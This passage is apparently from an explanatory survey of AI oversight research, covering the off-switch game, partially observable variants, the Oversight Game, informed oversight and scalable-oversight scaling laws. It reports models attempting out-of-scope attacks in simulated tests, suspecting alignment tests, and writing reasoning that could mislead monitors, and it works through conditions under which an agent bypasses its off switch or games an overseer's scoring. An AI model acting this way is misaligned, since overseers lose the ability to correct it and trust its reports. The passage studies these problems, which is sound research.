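On either account, the finding suggests that telling an agent a missing fact or asking it a question, which both work well when the agent is merely ignorant, are weaker remedies here. The agent may behave the same way after being told the fact, and its answer to a question can be correct but still be a poor guide to what it will do next. Zhang and colleagues' robot doesn't have this problem, because its planner rules out every plan that changes a locked feature. For a language model, a prohibition is just more text to weigh against the task, so an overseer also needs a way to block the action.

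The agent's reasons could also mislead an overseer that reads them. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a similar incident at Anthropic, in which an automated monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made it look acceptable. An overseer checking a plan should therefore determine independently who or what an action will affect.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an out-of-scope attack in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake. The other six models attempted one in 8% of runs or fewer. A low rate didn't always mean that a model respected the limits of its task. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or scope. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos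 5 and mostly cited harm or scope when they held back. But they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would remain outside testing.

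## Who should decide when each side knows something the other does not?

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' household robot, an agent that can act without permission needs its own reason to wait, and that reason must still hold when the agent knows things the overseer doesn't. For instance, a walker who has seen a second pit might do better to ignore an overseer who only knows about the first.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a choice the agent makes. The agent can disable its own off switch, and the paper shows when it would prefer not to.

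### Why an uncertain agent waits

The agent has a plan. It can carry out the plan at once without consulting the overseer, show the overseer the plan and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. The plan is worth U to the overseer, and switching off is worth 0. The agent wants whatever is best for the overseer, but only the overseer knows U for certain.

| Agent's choice | Overseer allows the plan | Overseer presses the switch |
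|---|---|---|
| act | U | U |
| wait | U | 0 |
| switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best for the agent because the overseer will allow the plan only if it is good. The agent gets the full benefit of a good plan and loses nothing from a bad one.

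The same argument works for any belief the agent might have, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

which means: choosing after you learn what the plan is worth is never worse, on average, than choosing beforehand. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the plan could be good and could also be bad. An agent that is 95% sure of the +10 would get 8.5 by acting, but it would get 9.5 by waiting. Only an agent with no doubt at all gains nothing.

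All of this depends on the overseer pressing the switch *because* the plan is bad. If the agent expects a power cut to stop it half the time, regardless of the plan's value, then waiting in the first example is worth half of −2, or −1, and the agent should switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same comparison with lightning. An agent has no reason to protect the switch if it thinks the overseer's decision to press it is unrelated to the plan's value.

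### What can go wrong with the argument

Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting in the first example is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This is positive until the overseer is wrong about 43% of the time, so the agent should wait even for a fairly unreliable overseer. The agent that is 95% sure should wait only if the overseer is wrong less than 9.5% of the time, and otherwise it should bypass the switch.

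Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do, the toddler doesn't, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for an agent whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

In the formula, Δ is the advantage of waiting over the next best option, π′ is how quickly the overseer's chance of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value, and C is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting more when the overseer's answers follow the plan's value more closely, but an agent with a strong opinion expects to lose more if it is overruled. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the agent holds and any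 pattern of mistakes by the overseer, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in simulations that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a designer makes the agent more uncertain than that so that it always waits, it becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

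The argument also assumes that answering the agent takes none of the overseer's time. The agent that is 95% sure gains only 1 by waiting, so if a question takes up overseer time worth 2, the agent should act without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines this assumption and two others, that the overseer is rational and that the game has only one round. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. If there are later rounds, an agent that lets itself be switched off gives up everything it could have learned and done in them.

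The overseer's answer is the agent's only source of information in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the overseer say more than yes or no by having the agent learn from the overseer's preferences about an underlying decision.

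Other critics doubt that the agent will have the right beliefs. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn what we really prefer. Carey, whose reply to the off-switch game is summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, asks for guarantees that rest on weaker assumptions. It would be better for an agent to obey a shutdown command whenever one small, checked module works, rather than only when all its prior beliefs are right.

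More obedience may not always be better, either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues on people who are not perfectly rational. An agent that works out what such a person wants can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

### When each side sees half the picture

Even if the overseer is perfectly rational and asking it questions has no downside, the argument has a gap, because the off-switch game assumes that the overseer knows U exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation, though both still want the same outcome.

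In the File Deletion Game, a user asks an agent to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent can see which one. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is always worth 0.

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
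|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, a user on version 1.0 expects an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. A user on version 2.0 expects an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. Users on version 2.0 lose nothing by not being asked, because they would have approved the legacy code anyway. Users on version 1.0 would have refused it, because it might have been the code that crashes their computer. Now it runs, and they get +3. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that this is the best the pair can do without talking, so under the best policy for the user, the agent sometimes bypasses the off switch.

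| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Agent always decides alone | 0.5 |
| Agent always waits | 1 |
| Agent runs legacy code, waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| One side tells the other everything it knows | 2 |

The last row follows from a more general result. If either side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision at no loss. Here is the idea of the proof, starting with a well-informed agent:

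1. Take the best possible pair of policies, in which the agent may sometimes wait.
2. Whenever the agent would wait, it can work out the overseer's answer, because it knows what the overseer has seen and how the overseer decides.
3. Let the agent do directly what that answer would have led to, which is to act after a yes and switch off after a no.
4. Every case ends as before, so an agent that never waits does just as well.

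If the overseer instead knows everything the agent knows, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. The agent can always wait, and the overseer chooses whatever action the best pair of policies would have produced.

The better-informed side doesn't have to know the other's observation exactly, as long as that observation would tell it nothing more about the situation. Garber and colleagues prove this by imagining that the worse-informed side gets a copy of everything the other has seen. The copy can't lower the best possible payoff, and the pair can reach that payoff without using the copy, so they could also have reached it without receiving one.

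Neither side has to know the whole situation for one to leave the decision to the other. If a user could see both the version and the code type, the agent could always leave the decision to the user, even if neither knew whether the disk was about to fail. Similarly, the overseer on the grid sees each proposed move and also knows about the pit. A walker who shares its goals therefore loses nothing by waiting, provided the overseer knows everything relevant that the walker knows.

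Some researchers would have the agent wait regardless. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of separate utilities that guarantee deference in an adapted version of this game, without relying on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. In the File Deletion Game, the user's average payoff is 0.75 lower when the agent always waits than under the best silent policy. But if the agent always waits and also reports the code type, the payoff is the full 2, so the user has no reason to want it to bypass the switch.

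How worrying the result is depends partly on the payoff function. In the model, the agent is set up to bypass the switch only when doing so raises a payoff that both sides share. Garber and colleagues point out that this payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so an agent could avoid shutdown to maximise the stated payoff at the expense of what was left out. They also leave open how often situations like their examples come up in practice.

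### Why better information can reduce deference

It would be convenient if deference increased steadily as the overseer learned more. It doesn't. In a second version of the file game there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If users can see only the first digit of their version, the agent should always wait. Users on 1.0 and 1.1 refuse everything, users on 2.0 agree to everything, and the average payoff is 1. If users can see the full number, the agent's best policy is to run type A without asking, and the average rises to 4/3.

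The reason is that asking about type A stops being worthwhile once users can tell versions 1.0 and 1.1 apart. Before then, asking avoids a loss of 2 on version 1.1 and forgoes a gain of 1 on version 1.0. Afterwards, users on 1.1 say yes because the average for their version is now positive, so asking no longer avoids the loss but still forgoes the gain.

Better information never lowers the best possible payoff here, but the best policy may then involve less waiting. Garber and colleagues show that giving the *agent* less information, or letting it send messages, can also make it wait less.

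The next table adapts the paper's proof about messages. It changes the last column to break a tie, because always waiting does equally well with the paper's original numbers. The user sees the row, the agent sees the column, and all twelve cells are equally likely.

| User sees | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

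With no messages, the agent should always wait. The user says yes only in row 4, which gives a total of 30 over the twelve cells. If the agent acted on Z without asking, the total would be 29.

Now suppose the agent can send one of two signals. It does best to use one for X and the other for Y, so that the user can also say yes to X in row 1 and to Y in row 2. This leaves no signal for Z, so an agent that sees Z and waits has to send one of those two, and the user will then say yes in row 4 and in one of the rows where Z loses 2. This reduces the value of waiting with Z from 10 to 8, which is less than the 9 from acting on it. The agent should therefore act on Z without asking, which gives a total of 39, compared with 38 if it always waits.

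With a third signal, the agent can report exactly what it sees and always wait, for a total of 43. So a little communication can make the agent defer less, even though with full communication it never needs to bypass the user. Garber and colleagues prove that one extra message can take an agent from always waiting to almost never waiting.

An agent's decision to wait can itself give the user information. Garber and colleagues observe that when the agent in the first file game waits, a user who knows its policy can conclude that the code is modern. This is useful only if the user draws that conclusion, and an overseer in a hurry may not.

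### An interface for asking

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) turns this kind of choice into an interface that a developer could put around an existing agent. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses either to *play* (go ahead) or to *ask*. At the same time, the overseer chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | the action goes ahead | the action goes ahead |
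| **Agent asks** | the action goes ahead | the overseer may replace the action or shut the agent down |

The overseer can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent submit to oversight when nobody can force it to.

Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by playing where it used to ask, the overseer doesn't lose. This guarantee has two conditions. The first is that the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that a single function Φ tracks both sides' incentives. When only one side changes its policy, that side's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each side's total value is therefore Φ plus a private term that its own policy can't affect.

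The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the overseer's private term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. An overseer paid per question would violate it.

With these conditions the proof is short:

1. The agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and doesn't lose by it. Its private term depends only on the overseer's policy, which hasn't changed, so Φ can't have fallen.
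2. The overseer's private term hasn't fallen either, by the ask-burden assumption.
3. The overseer's value is the sum of the two, so it hasn't fallen.

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward, but then the guarantee means only that what's good for one is good for the other. Overman and Bayati's reward subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Somebody still has to list the unsafe actions, and the guarantee doesn't protect against a danger that isn't on the list.

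It also doesn't ensure that the two sides end up cooperating. In one of their tests, stepping into lava costs 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Ignoring later steps, an agent about to enter lava faces these payoffs:

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the overseer is going to trust, asking only adds a penalty of 0.1, so the agent plays. If the agent is going to play, overseeing only adds a penalty of 0.1, so the overseer trusts. Neither can improve the outcome by switching alone, so the agent walks into the lava even though the guarantee still holds. Both would do far better in the bottom right corner, where the agent asks and the overseer oversees, but reaching it requires both to switch.

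Overman and Bayati do prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair that needs the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither side can do better by a change that preserves safety. They also extend the main guarantee to rewards that differ slightly. If each side's reward includes a private part of at most κ per step, and the agent benefits from switching to playing, the switch can leave the overseer worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With κ at 0.1, the penalty for one question, and γ at 0.99, this limit is 40, which is nearly as bad as stepping into the lava once.

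In the tests, an agent trained on a grid without lava had to cross the same grid after the researchers put lava on its usual route. The overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way, and could only substitute a random safe action. After the two trained together, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and each intervened about 28% of the time.

The other test used everyday software tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two language models learned the roles of agent and overseer on 114 scenarios and were tested on 30 new ones. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The models coordinated well, but the "human" was a language model that had learned alongside the agent and received the same reward, whereas a person overseeing an unfamiliar agent would not have had that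 practice.

### The robot that knows the shelf is unsafe

Both sides in the Oversight Game see the same situation and know what it is worth. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, keeps the interface but gives each side information the other lacks. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will bring down the load. The operator on the floor can't see this but knows how much each outcome matters, which the robot doesn't.

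| Outcome | Worth to the operator | Chance if the shelf is unsafe | Chance if the shelf is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Pick is 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |

The grasp is worth an average of −840 on an unsafe shelf (0.7 × (−1000) + 0.2 × (−700)) and +430 on a safe one (0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200). Before the robot looks, both sides put the chance of an unsafe shelf at 0.30. Asking subtracts 100 from the total, and overseeing subtracts nothing.

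The operator, who has only the 0.30 to go on, calculates

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49

and concludes that the grasp is worth allowing. The operator would object only if the chance of an unsafe shelf were above 430/1270, or about 34%.

The robot can see that the shelf is unsafe. But if the operator treats a question as routine and sticks to the 0.30, the operator will trust anyway. Asking would subtract 100 from the score and the load would still fall, for a total of −940 instead of −840. So the robot doesn't ask, the grasp goes ahead, and the operator never finds out that there was anything to ask about. This is the same result as in the top left corner of the lava table, even though this time the robot can see exactly what will happen.

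Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when a shelf is unsafe. A question then raises the operator's estimate from 30% to 100%, and the grasp is worth −840, so the operator stops it. The robot can't be sure that this will happen, because it doesn't know what kind of operator it has. It puts the chance at 0.5 that the operator has the values in the table, and otherwise the operator wouldn't want the grasp stopped even on an unsafe shelf. The average gain from asking, compared with always going ahead, is

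0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 0.3 × 320 = 96

which means: three times in ten the shelf is unsafe, and then a question costs 100 and has an even chance of avoiding a loss of 840. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of having the first kind of operator is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common unsafe shelves are. If they were rarer, a credible question would be useful less often, but it would be just as useful when it came.

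By asking, the robot gives the operator the one fact the operator lacks, so the operator can make the decision, as in Garber and colleagues' result about full communication. This works without giving the operator sensors or telling the robot how much harm a blocked aisle does. The robot also has no motive to raise a false alarm, because it shares the loss. If the shelf is safe, asking would lose 100 and might stop a grasp worth 430.

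A faulty sensor could still cause false alarms. If the robot also asked about a share f of the safe shelves, and the operator kept stopping the grasp, the average gain would be 96 − 220.5f, which falls to zero when f is about 44%. Yet a purely rational operator would keep heeding the questions until f was about 84%, because even a poor warning would raise an estimate of 30% above 34%. Between 44% and 84%, the operator is right to respond to each question, but everyone would be better off if the robot never asked.

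Tong's interface doesn't let the robot call off the grasp on its own, an option the off-switch game includes. Calling it off would avoid the loss from asking, but could disappoint an operator who wanted the grasp regardless. If such an operator values the grasp on an unsafe shelf at v, calling it off gains 0.3 × (420 − 0.5v) on average, which is more than 96 if v is below 200. Asking is better only if the robot's ignorance of the operator's values could lead to a large loss.

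Tong gives a parallel case in which a chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent. The agent discovers that its proposed change will expose a hidden bug and cause login failures. The executive knows how much reliability matters but can't read the code.

### What repeated rounds can repair

The operator's 30% estimate can change. In Tong's repeated version, the shelf is either safe or unsafe throughout, the robot proposes the same grasp each round, and the operator sees what happens. If loads keep falling, the operator's estimate will rise above 34%, even if the operator infers nothing from the robot's questions. From then on the operator is willing to step in, so the robot has a reason to ask.

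In the warehouse this takes a single round. A toppled stack or a dropped item can't happen on a safe shelf, so either one shows that the shelf is unsafe. The only other outcome on an unsafe shelf is a normal pick, which is twice as likely there as on a safe shelf. By Bayes' rule, a normal pick raises the estimated probability that the shelf is unsafe to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.035), or 46%, which is also enough. The average loss from learning this way is 840.

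Subtler faults take longer to detect. Tong proves that when no single outcome is conclusive, the operator takes between L/η and (L + M)/η rounds on average to change their mind. L is how far the operator's belief has to move, η is how much evidence an average round provides, and M is the most that one outcome can provide. All three are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the shelf is unsafe. If a fault only raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and the starting estimate and threshold are the same as before, then L is 0.18, η is 0.021 and M is 0.69, so the operator needs between 9 and 42 rounds on average.

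The robot can speed this up by asking, even though the operator will ignore the first question because Tong assumes that the operator responds one round late. That question lowers the payoff by 100, but the operator then realises that the shelf is unsafe and stops the grasp in every later round. Asking is better than never asking if the chance of having the first kind of operator is above 12% divided by γ, where γ is again the weight given to each later round. If γ is 0.9, the threshold is about 13%.

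A policy of never asking is easy to beat, and Tong does not resolve how asking compares with learning from outcomes. We can make that comparison in the warehouse. The first grasp goes ahead either way, and its outcome is enough to convince the operator, so the robot would lose 100 by telling the operator something they were about to see. Asking early makes more sense for the subtle fault, where it could save dozens of rounds.

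The model also makes repetition look more helpful than it is, in two ways. First, a hidden software bug can cause the same failure every day, but a stack of goods usually falls only once, and the next shelf may have a different problem. Second, a shutdown in this model lasts only one round, which avoids the objection to the off-switch game that the robot gives up its future by asking. Tong's list of open problems includes tasks in which each action changes the next situation.

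Neither way of learning saves the first load. To save it, the operator has to know what a question means before the robot asks one. Tong therefore recommends designing the interface to make questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. In this warehouse, it might be enough to tell operators on their first day that the robot asks only when it has found something wrong.

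## Can an overseer be sure it knows what the agent knows?

The warehouse robot could see a broken bracket that the operator couldn't. In most of the earlier examples, the overseer has the wider view, but only by assumption. Several results depend on this assumption, including Garber and colleagues' theorem that the side with more knowledge can decide alone. The assumption is hard to check when the agent is an AI that has learned from more data than any person could read.

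In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. Developers often train an agent by scoring its actions, and the agent learns to do whatever scores well. This produces good actions only if the overseer giving the scores knows everything the agent knows about how good those actions are. An overseer more intelligent than the agent may still lack some of that knowledge.

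### The copied novel

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the problem with the example of a system that learns to write original novels. If the system copied an existing novel with some changes, the person scoring it might never find the original, even if that person were much more intelligent than the system. The copying would be obvious with the two books side by side, but finding the original takes far more work than copying it.

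Suppose the system's own novels score 5 points, and a copied one scores 9 if the overseer doesn't notice and 0 if it does (these scores are invented). If the overseer catches a share q of the copies, copying scores 9(1 − q) on average. The system scores higher by copying if q is below 4/9, or about 44%.

Other mistakes by the overseer may do no such damage. The LessWrong contributor jessicat (2016) gives the exact condition in *Informed oversight*. Maximising the overseer's score is the same as maximising an action's true value, as far as the agent can tell, if the score is an "efficient" estimate of that value relative to the agent. An estimate is efficient in this sense if the agent can't predict which way it will be wrong. An overseer whose scores are off by two points at random meets the condition, because the agent can't predict which actions will score too high. An overseer that fails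 to detect copying doesn't meet it, because the agent knows that a copied novel will score too high.

### How a head start disappears

Now suppose the overseer starts out knowing everything the agent knows, and is the better thinker too. It can still be worse informed by the time it has to give a score, because the agent may have had thoughts in the meantime that the overseer hasn't. jessicat, who refers readers to Christiano's writing on "adequate oversight", shows this with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions:

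1. Both start with the same puzzle. The agent's task is to fill in some of the squares in a way that fits a complete solution.
2. The agent finds a complete solution and hands in part of it.
3. The overseer finds solutions of its own, but most of them don't match the agent's squares.
4. The agent knows that its squares belong to a complete solution, and the overseer can't tell.

If the puzzle had 10,000 equally likely solutions and the overseer had time to find 100, it would find the agent's solution only 1% of the time. (A newspaper Sudoku is too small for the example to work, since a computer could simply try to fill in the remaining squares.)

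The agent could settle the matter by handing in its complete solution, which is easy to check. Plagiarism is harder to rule out, because the original book proves that a novel is a copy, but no single document proves that it isn't. jessicat also gives a mathematical version that uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If the overseer wants random numbers, an agent that breaks the rules by using the function can prove it did so by revealing the input, but an agent that picked its number at random can't prove that it did.

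### What it would mean to be better informed

Christiano later tried to define the advantage an overseer needs. No overseer could be better informed in the sense that its estimates are closer to the truth on every question, because even a true fact can move an estimate the wrong way. For example, an overseer that watches a walker go from W1 through X1 to Y1 lowers its estimate of a fall from 60% to 33%, but the walker may still fall into the pit.

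Christiano's definition is therefore based on trust. Let X be any quantity we care about. The overseer epistemically dominates the agent, from our point of view, if

E[X | I] = E[the overseer's estimate of X | I]

for any information I about what the two of them believe. In words, whatever we learn about their beliefs, our best guess about X is what we expect the overseer's estimate to be. The warehouse operator doesn't dominate the robot. If we heard that the operator puts the chance of an unsafe shelf at 30% and the robot at 100%, we would side with the robot. The robot doesn't dominate the operator either, because only the operator knows how much a blocked aisle matters.

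An overseer is universal if it dominates every computation up to some level of complexity. Some limit is necessary because there is always a more complex computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Universality would solve the informed oversight problem by the following argument:

1. The overseer scores each action with its own estimate of the action's true value.
2. The agent has learned to choose the action with the highest score. If it chooses a₁ over a₂, the overseer's estimate for a₁ is at least as high.
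3. We trust the overseer's estimates even after learning what the agent believes. So we also expect a₁ to be at least as good as a₂, and nothing the agent knows would change our minds.

The conclusion concerns what we should expect, so we could still be unlucky. The argument also assumes that training has worked and that the agent is facing a situation like those in training.

To apply the definition, we have to say what a computation believes. We can ask an overseer built to answer questions what it believes, but we can't ask a chess program. We could instead assume the program is trying to win and work out from its moves which positions it considers good. Christiano requires the overseer to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method of this kind would attribute to the agent.

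Some computations are easy to dominate. Christiano thinks that a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't. Harder cases arise when developers search through many programs and keep one because it predicts well:

- If the program reasons from a few general rules, the overseer can test the rules against past data and follow the same steps.
- If it simulates a room atom by atom, its results also contain information about the people in the room. The overseer has to find out how facts about atoms translate into facts about people.
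- If it works for reasons nobody understands, the overseer can learn from experience that its predictions are good. But the program may calculate many other things on the way to a prediction, and the overseer may not know what these mean or whether to trust them.

Christiano worried most about the last kind. He worried less about agents that design other agents, because an overseer that understands the first agent's reasons for trusting its design can start from those reasons.

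*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more practical version of the problem. In it, a model predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, and the developers carry out the plan whose predicted pictures look best. Some plans would interfere with the cameras so that the pictures look fine whatever is happening. The model may have information that something is wrong, but an overseer that looks only at the pictures won't get it.

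### Doubts about the problem and the definition

Critics who discussed these ideas with Christiano online weren't sure there was a separate problem to solve. One asked why the overseer can't give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent limited to actions the overseer understands would be much less useful than its competitors. If the overseer instead accepts an action because similar ones have worked before, the agent may know why this one only looks good.

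The same critic pointed out that an overseer making its own decisions would sometimes approve a bad action too. Christiano answered that people usually understand why their own good ideas work, whereas training searches for whatever scores well. Suppose one action in a thousand is bad but gets a very high score. Someone who considers ten actions has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a search through 10,000 actions will find about ten and rank them above the rest.

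Christiano distinguished informed oversight from transparency, the study of how AI systems work inside. He described informed oversight as a goal that transparency might help to reach. The overseer doesn't need to understand everything the agent does, only what the agent knows that bears on how good an action is.

The definition of universality drew more serious objections. One was that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how rational it is, so anyone who attributes beliefs to it, by any method, is partly making them up. This seems right. Christiano had already said that he couldn't define a "reasonable" method precisely, and that this was the least formal part of his proposal.

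A second objection is that the definition depends on who is doing the trusting. If I know no chemistry, I may trust an overseer that would miss a chemical accident, and that overseer would still count as universal from my point of view. Christiano agreed that this was a flaw and expected the definition to change. An overseer that is merely very persuasive could pass for the same reason. A third objection is that an agent might look up its actions in a table. The table has no beliefs to dominate, but the process that filled it in may have had some, so the overseer has to dominate the whole training process as well as the finished agent.

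### Getting the agent to reveal what it knows

The most direct remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent arrived at its action. If the novelist looks books up in a library, a record of what it read would expose most copying. But it may have memorized a novel during training, leaving a trace only in the billions of numbers that make up the model. As jessicat points out, the overseer would have to understand how the particular agent thinks. jessicat would prefer a solution that doesn't depend on this. The agent's written reasoning is easier to read, but the tests of Mythos 5 showed that it can make a bad action look acceptable.

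Christiano also suggested that the agent submit a report with each action. If the agent writes a novel, the report could list the works the novel draws on. Taylor and colleagues note that it isn't clear what a report should contain in general, because a list of books won't reveal an offence unrelated to books.

The agent also needs a reason to write an honest report. We could try to give it one by adding a bonus for informative reports to the action's score. Saunders explains in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* why this can fail, and we can see it using the earlier scores. Let w be the bonus for each unit of information, and suppose an honest report contains three units if the novel is copied and one if it is original.

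| What the system hands in | Score for the novel | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own novel with a report | 5 | w | 5 + w |
| a copied novel without a report | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| a copied novel with an honest report | 0 | 3w | 3w |

The first option beats the second only if the bonus w is above 4, and it beats the third only if w is below 2.5. No bonus meets both conditions, so the system either copies and keeps quiet or copies in order to confess.

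Saunders proposes that the overseer score each novel before reading the report on it, but after reading all earlier reports, and give a bonus only for new information. With w at 1, the first copied novel and its confession earn 9 + 3 = 12. The overseer then knows what to look for, so another copy earns nothing and the system does better by writing its own novels. This works only if the overseer learns something general from a confession. If it learned only about that one book, the system could earn 12 points again for each of the other books in the library. The system might also learn to copy before it learns to explain what it did, and until then it would fool the overseer.

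In another proposal, the overseer makes up for rarely catching copies by punishing them very heavily. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, takes this principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. In the main example, a system writes essays with the help of a library, and the overseer can compare each essay with only a few of the books. Suppose it checks ten books out of 10,000, chosen at random. It then catches an essay copied from a single book one time in a thousand. With a penalty of 9,000 points, copying earns

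0.999 × 9 − 0.001 × 9,000 = −0.009

on average, so the system is better off writing its own essays.

A critic objected that an agent that learns from experience must receive the penalty before it can learn from it. With these numbers, a system that copied 1,000 essays would have a 37% chance of never being caught. It would have to copy about 81,000 essays to estimate the average result of copying to within about a point. Saunders replied that an agent could calculate the expected penalty without receiving it, or learn from examples that the developers prepare. The critic answered that prepared examples teach the agent to avoid only the kinds of copying they contain.

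Large penalties can also distort honest work. Suppose the system could write an original essay on Shakespeare worth 8 points, but sees a 2% chance that it will accidentally resemble 50 existing books. The overseer would catch such a resemblance about 4.9% of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.049 × 9,000, or about 8.8 points. An essay on an obscure blog post would be worth 5 points and have a 2% chance of resembling one book. Its expected penalty is only 0.18 points, so the system will write that essay instead. Saunders shows that the overseer could correct for this if it knew its exact chance of detecting each offence, but admits that this is unrealistic.

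### Tests with weaker overseers

Researchers can test how well a weaker overseer judges a stronger system, but only on questions whose answers they already know. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. An overseer with a rating of E_G beats an opponent with a rating of E_H with probability

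p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

which means that a player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating and separate ratings for the two sides of each game, because some games favour the overseer. The table gives the estimated success rates when the overseer's general rating is 400 points lower.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
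| Debate | decide which side of an argument is correct | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best by far, but a judge who chose between two answers at random would be right half the time. Debate is more promising because better models were better judges in most of the debate tests but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers.

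In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. If the game favours neither side, overseeing across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time in one step, but only 6% of the time in two steps of 200 points (0.24 × 0.24). If the game gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, the success rate across the same gap is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. Nested oversight therefore helps only in games that already favour the overseer, and even then adding more steps eventually lowers the success rate.

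*Debate* also applies directly to the novelist, because a second model could look for any book the first one copied. If it finds one, the overseer can compare the two books. If it finds nothing, that is useful evidence only if the second model is good at finding copies. Suppose that 30% of the novels are copies. If a model that finds 90% of copies finds nothing, the chance that the novel is a copy falls to about 4%. If the model finds only 20% of copies, the chance falls to about 26%.

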